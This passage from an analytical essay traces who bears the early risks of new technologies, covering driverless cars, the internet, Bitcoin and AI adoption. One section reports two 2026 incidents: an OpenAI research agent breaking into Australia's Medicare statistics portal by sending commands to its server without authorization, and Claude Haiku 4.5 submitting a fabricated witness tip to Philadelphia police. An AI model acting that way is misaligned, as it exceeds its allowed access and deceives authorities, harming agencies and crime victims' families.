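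Other technologies were first used on people with little power and went no further. American courts began fitting offenders with electronic ankle tags in the 1980s, and immigration officials adopted them about two decades later, but the tags have not spread to lawyers and doctors. Courts, journalists and the claimants themselves stopped or discredited MiDAS and Robodebt before they could spread to more powerful groups. That took years, but it suggests that people with little power can sometimes get results too.

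Other technologies reached better-off people or the general public first. Advertisers began tracking people across the web in the 1990s, when internet users were richer and better educated than average. In 2022, British supermarkets tried self-checkout software that guesses a shopper's age from their face. In 2025, the Home Office announced plans to test the same kind of software on young asylum seekers whose age was in dispute. A wrong guess that delays a shopper by a minute could put a child seeking asylum in accommodation with adults.

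Better-off people often take up useful new tools first, as the richest farmers did in most of Cancian's studies. Doctorow could reply that his claim is only about oppressive tools, but the same tool can be useful to one person and oppressive to another. A wealthy family chooses to buy a home camera and controls much of what it records. The camera also records the nanny and the courier, who have much less say. Whether this technology starts with the well-off or with less powerful people therefore depends on whether one counts its buyers or the people it records.

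A technology can follow Doctorow's route without being oppressive. Inoculation went from Newgate prisoners to charity children to the royal family, and it greatly benefited those who came last. Doctorow's claim about where technologies start holds up better than his claim that they then spread upwards. An institution that wants to try something people would resist has good reason to start with those who cannot resist, but whether the technology spreads from there depends on whether it is useful, profitable or successfully opposed. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens across a representative set of technologies, so the examples on both sides may be unusual.

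### Driverless cars and other people on the road

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with such a car. Uber had adopted the technology and an employee was sitting behind the wheel to supervise it, but Herzberg had no connection with the company or the employee.

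The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 40 miles per hour, that is roughly 100 metres, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. But the software had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an emergency, then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to stop the car reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking Volvo built into the car.

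The supervising employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television show on her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She should have been watching the road, but Uber chose to test an unreliable system in public with one bored person as the main safeguard.

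The evidence on today's best driverless cars is much better. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

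Waymo was involved in both studies of its cars, but it would be hard to produce such large gaps in crash reports and insurance claims through careful choice of method alone. The studies provide weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles even at the human rate. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars in the cities where they drive, and are not evidence that a new company's prototype is safe.

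If these figures are right, pedestrians in Phoenix or San Francisco are now safer around a Waymo than around an ordinary car. Herzberg was exposed to a far worse self-driving car, and her death helped reveal its faults. The early risk therefore fell on different bystanders from those who benefit now.

Companies have not always been frank about the risks. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The authorities at least knew that something had happened, because a woman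 was badly injured in the road.

### Two AI agents on government websites

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and neither the government nor the agent's developer, OpenAI, noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

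The agent found that it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). Neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

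Medicare is run by Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, so the same agency has both adopted automation early and been exposed to someone else's. This time, OpenAI was training and evaluating its own models, and the agency was neither a customer nor a participant.

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Staff spent several days confirming and fixing the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

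Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company says it waited because it wanted to investigate and provide a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. For those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owners did not know about. Arguably, the agent did Australia a favour by finding the hole before a criminal did, but only once somebody passed the information on.

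The second incident took place on 18 July. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. Claude filled in the form as a possible witness and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

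The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it in its own logs on 28 September, and the company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The two delays were almost equally long overall but had different causes:

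| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Time until the developer found it | up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Further time until it told the agency | at least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to find its incident but much quicker to report it. The Philadelphia police still called the delay "unacceptable", and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also called OpenAI's conduct "unacceptable".

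The direct harm in both cases appears to have been small. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it had found, including the false tip, as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of what happened, but the harm could have been greater, because a spam filter stopped the tip and Anthropic's own precautions did not. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, and a grieving family might have heard that there was a new lead. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police stressed that unsolved cases involve real victims and families.

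The political consequences have been larger, at least in Australia. The government set up a taskforce and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament. In Philadelphia, police officials met representatives of Anthropic, which has said it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

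Both companies also cut off live internet access. OpenAI did so in the research environments involved, and Anthropic did so for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. OpenAI's research agents now get saved copies of web pages instead. With saved copies, an agent in June could have done much of its research on medical spending without sending any commands to the Medicare server.

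## How early risk fell in the internet and crypto

The internet began as a tool for researchers, most of whom had little reason to fear one another. Its early users benefited, as did early Bitcoin adopters, at least those who kept their coins. Much of the harm from both technologies fell on people who joined later. In heart transplantation, by contrast, the first patients did worst.

### The first people online

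The internet grew out of Arpanet, which the US Defense Department's research agency set up in 1969 to study computer networks and connect researchers. According to a report by Congress's auditors, GAO (1989), the internet had about 200 connected computers in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989, with over half a million users. Most users were scientists and engineers, and email was the most common use. People doing government-sponsored research generally paid nothing to use the network.

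The World Wide Web brought in a wider public, but its first users were still an unusual group. In January 1994 GVU, a research centre at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran the first public survey conducted on the web, and 94% of respondents were men. *Surveying the Territory* (Kehoe and Pitkow, 1996) reports that the share had fallen to 69% by the fifth survey, in April 1996. The share of respondents with doctorates fell from more than 13% in the second survey to 4% in the fifth. GVU (1996) estimated that respondents to the fifth survey still had an average household income of $59,000, compared with about $47,000 for all American households.

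People chose whether to answer these surveys, so they may not represent everyone online. But telephone surveys of random samples found a similar balance of men and women. The market researcher Nielsen and the industry group CommerceNet polled people in the United States and Canada twice within a year, and Los Angeles Times' *The Net May Snare Us All* gives the results:

| Share of internet users | August 1995 | March–April 1996 |
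|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 60% |
| College graduates | 56% | 39% |
| Income above $80,000 | 27% | 17% |
| Computer professionals | 23% | 11% |

These figures probably exaggerate the change. Critics thought the first poll had overstated internet use, and the pollsters refined their method for the second. In 1995, 10% of people polled were online and 23% of those were computer professionals, or 2.3% of everyone polled. In 1996, 17% were online and 11% of those were computer professionals, or 1.9% of everyone polled. Computer professionals were unlikely to be leaving the internet in 1996, so the first poll had probably reached too many of them.

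The online population did broaden, though. Pew Research Center's *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* reports that 41% of American adults were online, up from 23% two years earlier. According to CBS News, 52% of those who had joined within the past year were women, and 40% had never attended college.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It got in through flaws in two common programs, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let users move between trusted machines without one. Copies piled up on each infected computer until it slowed down or stopped.

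Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. Newspapers reported about 6,000, apparently because someone took an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected and applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely, and estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range is too low, because two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500, mostly in staff time.

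The victims were unusually able to fix the problem themselves. Researchers at Berkeley had posted repairs for both flaws by the following night, and most sites were clear of the worm within two days. GAO reports that university experts did most of this work and government staff did little. But some sites had no expert on hand and received conflicting advice, and *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes disruption that lasted "for many days".

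Even if the Morris worm cost $10 million, that was about $20 per internet user, and universities and laboratories paid most of it. They had money and technical skill to help them absorb the loss. They were also lucky that the worm did not delete or alter files. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it do so.

The worm led to some protection for later users. Within weeks, the Defense Department funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. But more than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the flaws it used. People also kept choosing bad passwords. In one earlier study, researchers could guess up to 30% of passwords by trying the account name and a few variations.

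### When the public joined

In May 2000, an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" caused some of the harm the experts had feared. Opening the attachment ran a program that overwrote files and sent itself to everyone in the user's address book. It reached millions of computers within days, and many of their owners had no colleague who could analyze the program.

Fraud has since become a much larger problem. In 2024 people reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's internet crime centre. That is about $50 for every American, but the losses were concentrated in about 860,000 complaints, which averaged roughly $19,000 each. A laboratory that lost staff time to the Morris worm in 1988 could absorb the cost, whereas many of these fraud victims lost savings. People over 60 lost nearly $4.9 billion, more than any other age group.

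A network can become more dangerous simply by growing. Suppose a scam fools one user in 100,000. Among the half a million people online in 1988, it would have fooled five, and they would have had little to lose because nobody banked or shopped there. Among five billion users, it fools 50,000, many with money a criminal can reach from another country, so the same scam becomes worth running.

Later users may still have been better off online. They got a far more useful internet than the researchers of 1988 had, and most never lost $19,000. But the first users' good experience was a poor guide to the risk a retired person would face thirty years later.

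### Who used Bitcoin first

Many of the ideas behind Bitcoin came from the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who started a mailing list in 1992 to discuss how encryption could protect people from governments and companies. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, announced the design on a cryptography mailing list in 2008. Hal Finney, a cypherpunk, was one of the first to run the software and received the first transfer, of ten bitcoins, in January 2009.

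At this stage a user's computer could earn new bitcoins by mining, which means helping to maintain the blockchain, the public record of every transaction. Finney later recalled that he gave up mining because his computer ran hot and the fan noise bothered him. He and the other early users risked little more than electricity and some spare time. In May 2010 a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Those bitcoins would have been worth $690 million at the November 2021 price.

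The next large group wanted to buy things they could not safely pay for by card. Silk Road, an online market best known for illegal drugs, opened in 2011 and took payment in bitcoin. Its customers risked being arrested or defrauded, but they could spend their coins within days, so they did not need to care about bitcoin's long-term price.

The illegal share of Bitcoin's use is disputed. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) started with users whose coins the authorities had seized and a few other known cases. They then looked for people who traded mostly with this group and, separately, for people who behaved like it, for example by trying to hide their transactions. They estimated that illegal activity involved 26% of users, 46% of transactions and 23% of the dollar value. The share had been falling since 2016 as speculators arrived and criminals found currencies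 that were harder to trace.

*Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2022) found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of Bitcoin volume. Much of the gap between this estimate and that of Foley and colleagues comes from what each team counted. Foley and colleagues wanted to study payments for goods and services, so they left out transfers involving exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrencies. Makarov and Schoar attribute about three quarters of the volume to exchanges and similar traders, and if all of that were left out, an activity that makes up 3% of the total would make up about 12% of the remainder.

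Makarov and Schoar also argue that the higher estimate counts some money twice, since criminals often pass coins through a long chain of their own addresses. Their own figure may be too low, because it includes only services that someone has identified as illegal. Both results fit the possibility that illegal buyers were important among people who used Bitcoin to pay for things but unimportant among those who bought it as an investment.

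### The losses at Mt. Gox

Many early users did lose their coins. Mt. Gox, an exchange in Tokyo, handled most of the world's Bitcoin trading in 2013. In February 2014 it stopped withdrawals and filed for bankruptcy, saying that about 850,000 bitcoins, worth nearly half a billion dollars, were missing. That was about 7% of all the bitcoins in existence. The company soon found 200,000 of them in an old wallet. In 2023 American prosecutors charged two Russians with stealing about 647,000 bitcoins from the exchange, starting in 2011, so the thefts had apparently gone on for years while customers kept trading there.

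Repayments in bitcoin from the bankruptcy began only in July 2024, when the price was around $60,000. Someone with 10 bitcoins on the exchange in early 2014 had lost about $5,000. If they got back 15% of their coins ten years later, they received about $90,000. They did much worse than a cypherpunk who kept 10 bitcoins at home, but far better than most people who put $5,000 into a bankrupt company. Anyone who had sold their claim before then, or who had needed the money in 2014, missed most of this gain.

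### What app downloads reveal about later buyers

The best-known study of later buyers is *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. It uses data on more than 200 cryptocurrency trading apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. Over that period, the price of a bitcoin rose from about $250 to a peak of $69,000, and the apps' average number of daily users rose from 119,000 to a peak of more than 32 million.

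New users tended to arrive about two months after the price went up. New buyers could themselves have been pushing the price up, so Auer and colleagues looked at two shocks that had little to do with demand from ordinary investors. In 2021 China cracked down on Bitcoin mining, the price fell by 39%, and the flow of new users in other countries slowed by 30%. In January 2022 unrest in Kazakhstan disrupted mining there, the price fell by 19%, and the flow of new users in other countries slowed by 15%. People seem to have joined because the price was rising, so many of them joined when it was high.

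The apps don't record what anyone earned, so Auer and colleagues estimated it in two ways. First, 73% of downloads took place when a bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above the price in October 2022. Anyone who bought on the day of one of those downloads and held until then would have been facing a loss. Second, if each person had bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they joined and in every later month, 81% would have lost money, and the median investor would have lost $431 out of $900.

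The simulations include some people who downloaded an app but never bought anything, and they count people who used several apps more than once. The results depend even more on the date at which gains and losses are measured. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, so everyone in both simulations would have made a profit if they had held until then. People who sold during the crash, or who bought one of the many coins that never recovered, would not have. A bitcoin cost about $126,000 in October 2025, but the price had fallen by roughly a third by late November, leaving newer buyers with losses.

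Nearly 40% of the app users were men under 35. Auer and colleagues also report that young men responded to price rises more strongly than other groups, but this may only reflect how many users were young men. They measured the number of extra users in each group, and the differences closely match each group's share of all users. If every group responded equally strongly, a group with twice as many members would probably still add twice as many new users.

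### Who sold to them

Auer and colleagues found that when bitcoin's price rose, small holdings tended to grow and the very largest, those above 100,000 bitcoins, tended to shrink. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, found a similar pattern during the two crashes of 2022, which followed the collapse of TerraUSD, a token meant to stay at one dollar, and the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX. In the days after each shock, addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoins reduced their holdings while those with less than one added to theirs. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that large investors probably cashed out at the expense of small ones.

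This conclusion is less secure than the finding about when people joined, because the data track addresses, and one address can hold coins for thousands of people. Makarov and Schoar report that the exchange Binance kept about 300,000 bitcoins in offline storage in 2021, and that exchanges typically use only a few addresses for this. When FTX failed, many worried customers moved their coins from other exchanges to their own wallets. These transfers would have reduced the balances of large addresses and increased those of small ones even if none of those customers had sold anything.

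Makarov and Schoar tried to separate exchanges from individual investors by tracing where each large address got its coins. They estimate that at the end of 2020 the 1,000 largest investors held about 3 million bitcoins and the 10,000 largest held about 5 million, around a quarter of the bitcoins in circulation. If Bitcoin had 71 million owners, as one industry estimate put it, those 10,000 investors were 0.014% of them. By comparison, the richest 0.1% of American households held about 16% of the country's wealth. Ownership of any single asset is usually more concentrated than wealth as a whole, so this comparison makes Bitcoin look a little more unusual than it is.

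Some of these coins may be lost for good because the owner has forgotten the password. But of the 2.8 million bitcoins held by the top 1,000, only 0.8 million had not moved since 2017. Not all of the largest owners were early. Many big balances date from the price surges of 2014 and 2017–18, when a rich person could simply buy a large amount.

Ownership has spread since then, but owners are still not typical of the population. In 2025 Gallup found that 14% of American adults owned cryptocurrency, compared with 25% of men aged 18 to 49. Women made up less than 35% of the app users in Auer and colleagues' data, more than a decade after Bitcoin began. By comparison, about half of new internet users were women within five years of the first web survey.

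### Where the first adopter's gain comes from

Unlike a share in a company, which can pay its owner out of the company's profits, a bitcoin pays nothing, so an owner who wants dollars has to find a buyer. Suppose Ann mines a coin at a cost of $1 and sells it to Ben for $100. Ben sells it to Carla for $10,000, and Carla sells it to Dev for $60,000. Ann, Ben and Carla have made $59,999 between them, which is what Dev paid minus Ann's $1 cost. If the price then falls to $20,000, Dev has lost $40,000 on paper. If it rises to $100,000, he can sell at a profit, and his buyer takes on the same risk.

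Investors as a group can therefore take out only what other buyers put in, less what goes to miners and exchanges. New buyers also help raise the price. In Auer and colleagues' statistical model, an unexpected 12% rise in the number of app users immediately raised the price by about 6%. (They write in their conclusion that new entry does not help predict the price, but their test results indicate that it does.) An early holder thus has a financial reason to recruit other people, whether or not he expects them to profit.

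This arithmetic leaves out anything Bitcoin is useful for. A Silk Road customer got goods in exchange for coins, and someone whose government freezes bank accounts may be glad to own a coin even if they lose money on it. The more people use a cryptocurrency in these ways, the less its value to them depends on reselling it at a higher price.

An early patient has no comparable stake in whether others follow. Philip Blaiberg's survival with a new heart did not depend on other people having the operation after him, though what his doctors learned could make it safer for them. The first patients bore most of the suffering, and the benefit went to later patients they would never meet.

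In 1958 the American economist Willard Cochrane described a third arrangement, in which farmers who adopt a better method gain at first and then lose the gain as others follow. Suppose wheat sells for $100 a tonne and costs $90 to grow, so a farmer producing 100 tonnes makes $1,000. A new seed cuts the cost to $70, and the first farmer to plant it makes $3,000. As other farmers plant it, they produce more wheat, but people don't eat much more bread, so the price falls to $80. The first farmer makes $1,000 again, and anyone still using the old seed loses $1,000.

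Cochrane called this a treadmill, because farmers have to keep adopting new methods just to stay where they are. The first farmer made extra profit by growing wheat more cheaply and would have kept it longer if nobody had copied him, whereas Bitcoin's first buyers needed others to buy after them in order to profit. On the treadmill, the lasting benefit goes to people who buy bread, and farmers who adopt late or cannot afford to adopt lose money. If the richest farmers adopt first, as in most of Cancian's studies, the losers will tend to be poorer farmers.

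### Do later entrants inherit safety or losses?

These cases suggest a test for any new technology: whether people who join later inherit safety from those who went first, or inherit their losses. One way to apply it is to compare people who joined at different times over an equal period after joining. The simulations of Bitcoin investors don't do this, because they judge everyone by the price on the same date, when the earliest buyers had already had years to profit. A rough alternative is to look at people who bought at the top of each boom and see how they stood a year later:

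| Date of peak | Approximate price | Approximate price a year later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | $30 | $6 | 80% |
| December 2013 | $1,150 | $375 | 67% |
| December 2017 | $19,500 | $3,500 | 82% |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | $17,000 | 75% |

Buying crypto at the peak was about as dangerous in 2021 as in 2011, despite a decade of other people's experience, and far more people were now exposed to the risk. Trusting an exchange also remained dangerous. When FTX failed, eight years after Mt. Gox, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing.

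The evidence from the internet is mixed, so it makes sense to apply the test to each kind of harm separately. Later users benefited from repairs to the flaws that the Morris worm exploited in 1988, and from teams responsible for responding to future worms. But weak passwords and slow repairs persisted, and later users also faced fraudsters, who had little reason to be online in 1988.

Comparing harm over time is possible only after enough people have adopted a technology and some have been hurt. The source of the first adopters' gains is often clear much sooner. In 1968 nobody could be sure that heart transplants would become safer. But in 2011 it was already clear that a bitcoin paid no income, so an investor could get rich from it only if someone else paid more for it.

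## Who is using AI first and who bears its early costs

By early 2026 about half of American adults used AI chatbots, a far larger group than the researchers on Arpanet or the first Bitcoin miners. On average, AI users are still richer and better educated than people who don't use AI. But the first users differ a lot from one AI product to another, and some of the early costs may be falling on people who don't appear in surveys of users.

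### Income, education and age

In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and 57% said yes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) gives the results by group:

| Group | Someone in the household used AI |
|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 40% |
| Income of $150,000 or more | 77% |
| Did not finish high school | 30% |
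| Bachelor's degree | 75% |
| Employed | 67% |
| Unemployed (may include retired people) | 44% |

Asking about households probably exaggerates the income gap. Suppose everyone, rich or poor, has a 35% chance of using AI, independently of the people they live with. Someone who lives alone would report use 35% of the time, but someone in a household of three would report it 73% of the time (1 − 0.65³). Larger households often have more than one earner and so a higher income, which would make richer people seem more likely to use AI than they are. The question also obscures age differences. Adults aged 40 to 54 reported the most use (65%), perhaps because many live with teenagers.

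The income gap remains when pollsters ask about individuals. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 49% said they ever used AI chatbots. The share was 41% among people with lower incomes, 49% among those with middle incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) breaks down the same survey by age, including what people expect AI to do to society over the next 20 years:

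| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect a negative effect on society | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 15% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most pessimistic about AI. A student who is pessimistic about AI can still have reason to use it, because refusing would not slow the technology down and might leave them behind their classmates. Richer people are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives. Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of upper-income adults expected that effect to be positive, twice the share among lower-income adults.

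The gap between men and women in chatbot use has mostly closed, much as it did in web use. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. By 2026 the figures were 50% for men and 47% for women, although men were still more likely to use one every day (27% versus 20%). Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

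Some people use AI without deciding to. Among people aged 65 and over, 38% read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 23% use chatbots. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 22% of people in households that used AI felt they had control over when they used it.

### Use at work, and between firms and countries

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. Six months earlier, the figures were 50%, 28% and 13%, according to a survey of 23,717 employees (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Daily use in August was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

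Most people who use AI at work still spend most of the working day without it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 national survey of people aged 18 to 64, 45% of those with jobs used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for work. But it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they use it for about 14% of their working time, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

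Employees who use AI report working faster and more creatively. But *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that they were also more likely to have good jobs already. Because of this selection effect, simply comparing users with non-users would attribute to AI advantages that users already had. Asking users what has changed since they started using AI avoids part of the problem, though it relies on their memory. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup AI had cut the time they spend writing and looking things up, but most said their work took about as much mental effort as before.

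AI use varies among firms as it does among people. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's August survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI. The overall Census figure and Gallup's can both be right because the first counts businesses, most of which are small, while the second counts employees, many of whom work for large firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 17% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of those with 250 or more.

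Eurostat's figures also ranged from about 5% of firms in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Richer countries generally use AI more, but there are exceptions. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 28% in the United States. Microsoft used data from its products rather than a survey, which may partly explain why its American figure is so far below Pew's.

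### Different products attract different first users

Many of ChatGPT's first users were wary of it. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society surveyed 344 users in the first four months after its release in November 2022. They sorted the users into four types by motive and attitude. The largest group, about 36%, were cautious adopters, who were curious but weighed the benefits against their worries. Another 26% were enthusiasts, 21% were "naive pragmatists" who mainly wanted convenience and results, and 18% were tentative "reserved explorers". Every group except the pragmatists had serious privacy concerns, yet they kept using ChatGPT.

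This typology helps correct the idea that early users are unworried, but it rests on a small sample. Nobody had a complete list of ChatGPT users to sample at random, so the percentages may not hold for early users in general. The number of types also depends on which questions researchers ask and how they group the answers. The survey covered only users, so it can't show how they differed from non-users.

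Older people were more likely than younger people to try the AI assistant on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, reversing the usual age pattern. The assistant, Wendao, is built into Ctrip's app and answers questions about hotels and sights. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 million people who logged in between 10 and 24 July 2025, and counts as adopters the 6.1% who had ever started a chat with Wendao. The rate was 10.7% among people aged 50 and over and 4.6% among those under 24. Women adopted it slightly more than men (7.1% against 6.0%), and the rate among the platform's most loyal customers was 12.8%.

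Older people may have adopted the assistant more often because it helps those who find keyword searches awkward and requires no new account or technical skill. Adopters had also been logged in for more than twice as long as other users, but Yan and colleagues point out that this link may reflect exposure to the assistant's icon more than interest in AI. After adjustment for activity on the platform, people aged 50 and over were still 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to have adopted than the youngest group, so heavy use doesn't fully explain the age difference.

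The study also covers only one company's customers, and a 60-year-old who books holidays on a phone may be more at ease with technology than most people of that age. It counts anyone who started a single chat as an adopter, which is a very low bar. Someone who asked Wendao about a museum and someone who let an agent manage their inbox would both count as AI users in most surveys, but they took very different risks.

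*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) studies who hands work over to agents by looking at the "skills" people have built, which are files of instructions that many agents can load to do a particular task. Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 of these files from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used a language model to turn each file's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for about 18,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. Each task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and each occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

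Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041, and roofers, dentists and bartenders were also near the bottom. Half of all occupations scored between 0.09 and 0.12. Among jobs that normally require a bachelor's degree, those paying twice as much scored about 0.025 higher, after adjusting for how much of the work AI tools could speed up. Among jobs that require a master's degree or more, those paying twice as much scored about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly educated professionals may do work that is hard to specify in advance, or may be able to specify it but choose not to, though their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

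A more basic doubt is whether the score measures adoption. Nobody recorded the occupations of the people who wrote the files, and a programmer can write a skill for an accountant who never uses it. The score also averages over every file, so a task scores well by resembling the typical file. If 10,000 of the 888,000 files suited a dermatologist's task perfectly, they would add only about 0.01 to that task's score. Doctors and lawyers may also have good reasons to keep their files private.

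The ranking changed little when Lee and colleagues used a separate marketplace of about 53,000 skills, so it isn't specific to GitHub. But it correlated only weakly (0.26) with a measure of how much people in each occupation use Anthropic's Claude. Lee and colleagues think this is because people build agents only for work that AI can do reliably, whereas asking a chatbot takes almost no effort. It could equally mean that the score mostly reflects how the tasks are worded. The study is decent evidence about which kinds of work attract people who build agents, but much weaker evidence about whether surgeons or roofers use those agents.

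### Young workers in exposed jobs

The people who lose from AI at work may have had no say in adopting it. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They had first reported such a gap a year earlier, when they estimated it at 13% from the payroll records of millions of workers.

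The 19% gap measures employment in exposed jobs relative to a comparison group, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. A 10% fall in the exposed jobs and an 11% rise in the comparison group would produce the same gap (0.90/1.11 is 0.81). Many of the people affected would be graduates who never got a first job. Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job AI could do or assist with, so an exposed worker's employer may not have adopted AI.

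At about the same time, in 2022, interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Morgan Frank and colleagues make one version of this objection in their 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. If they are right, something other than chatbots started the decline, although AI could still have made it worse later.

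Evidence from France is partly similar. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Hiring can fall without reducing employment if fewer people leave. If a firm of 100 people normally loses and hires ten a year, and now loses and hires eight, it offers 20% fewer openings but stays the same size, and its existing employees would notice little.

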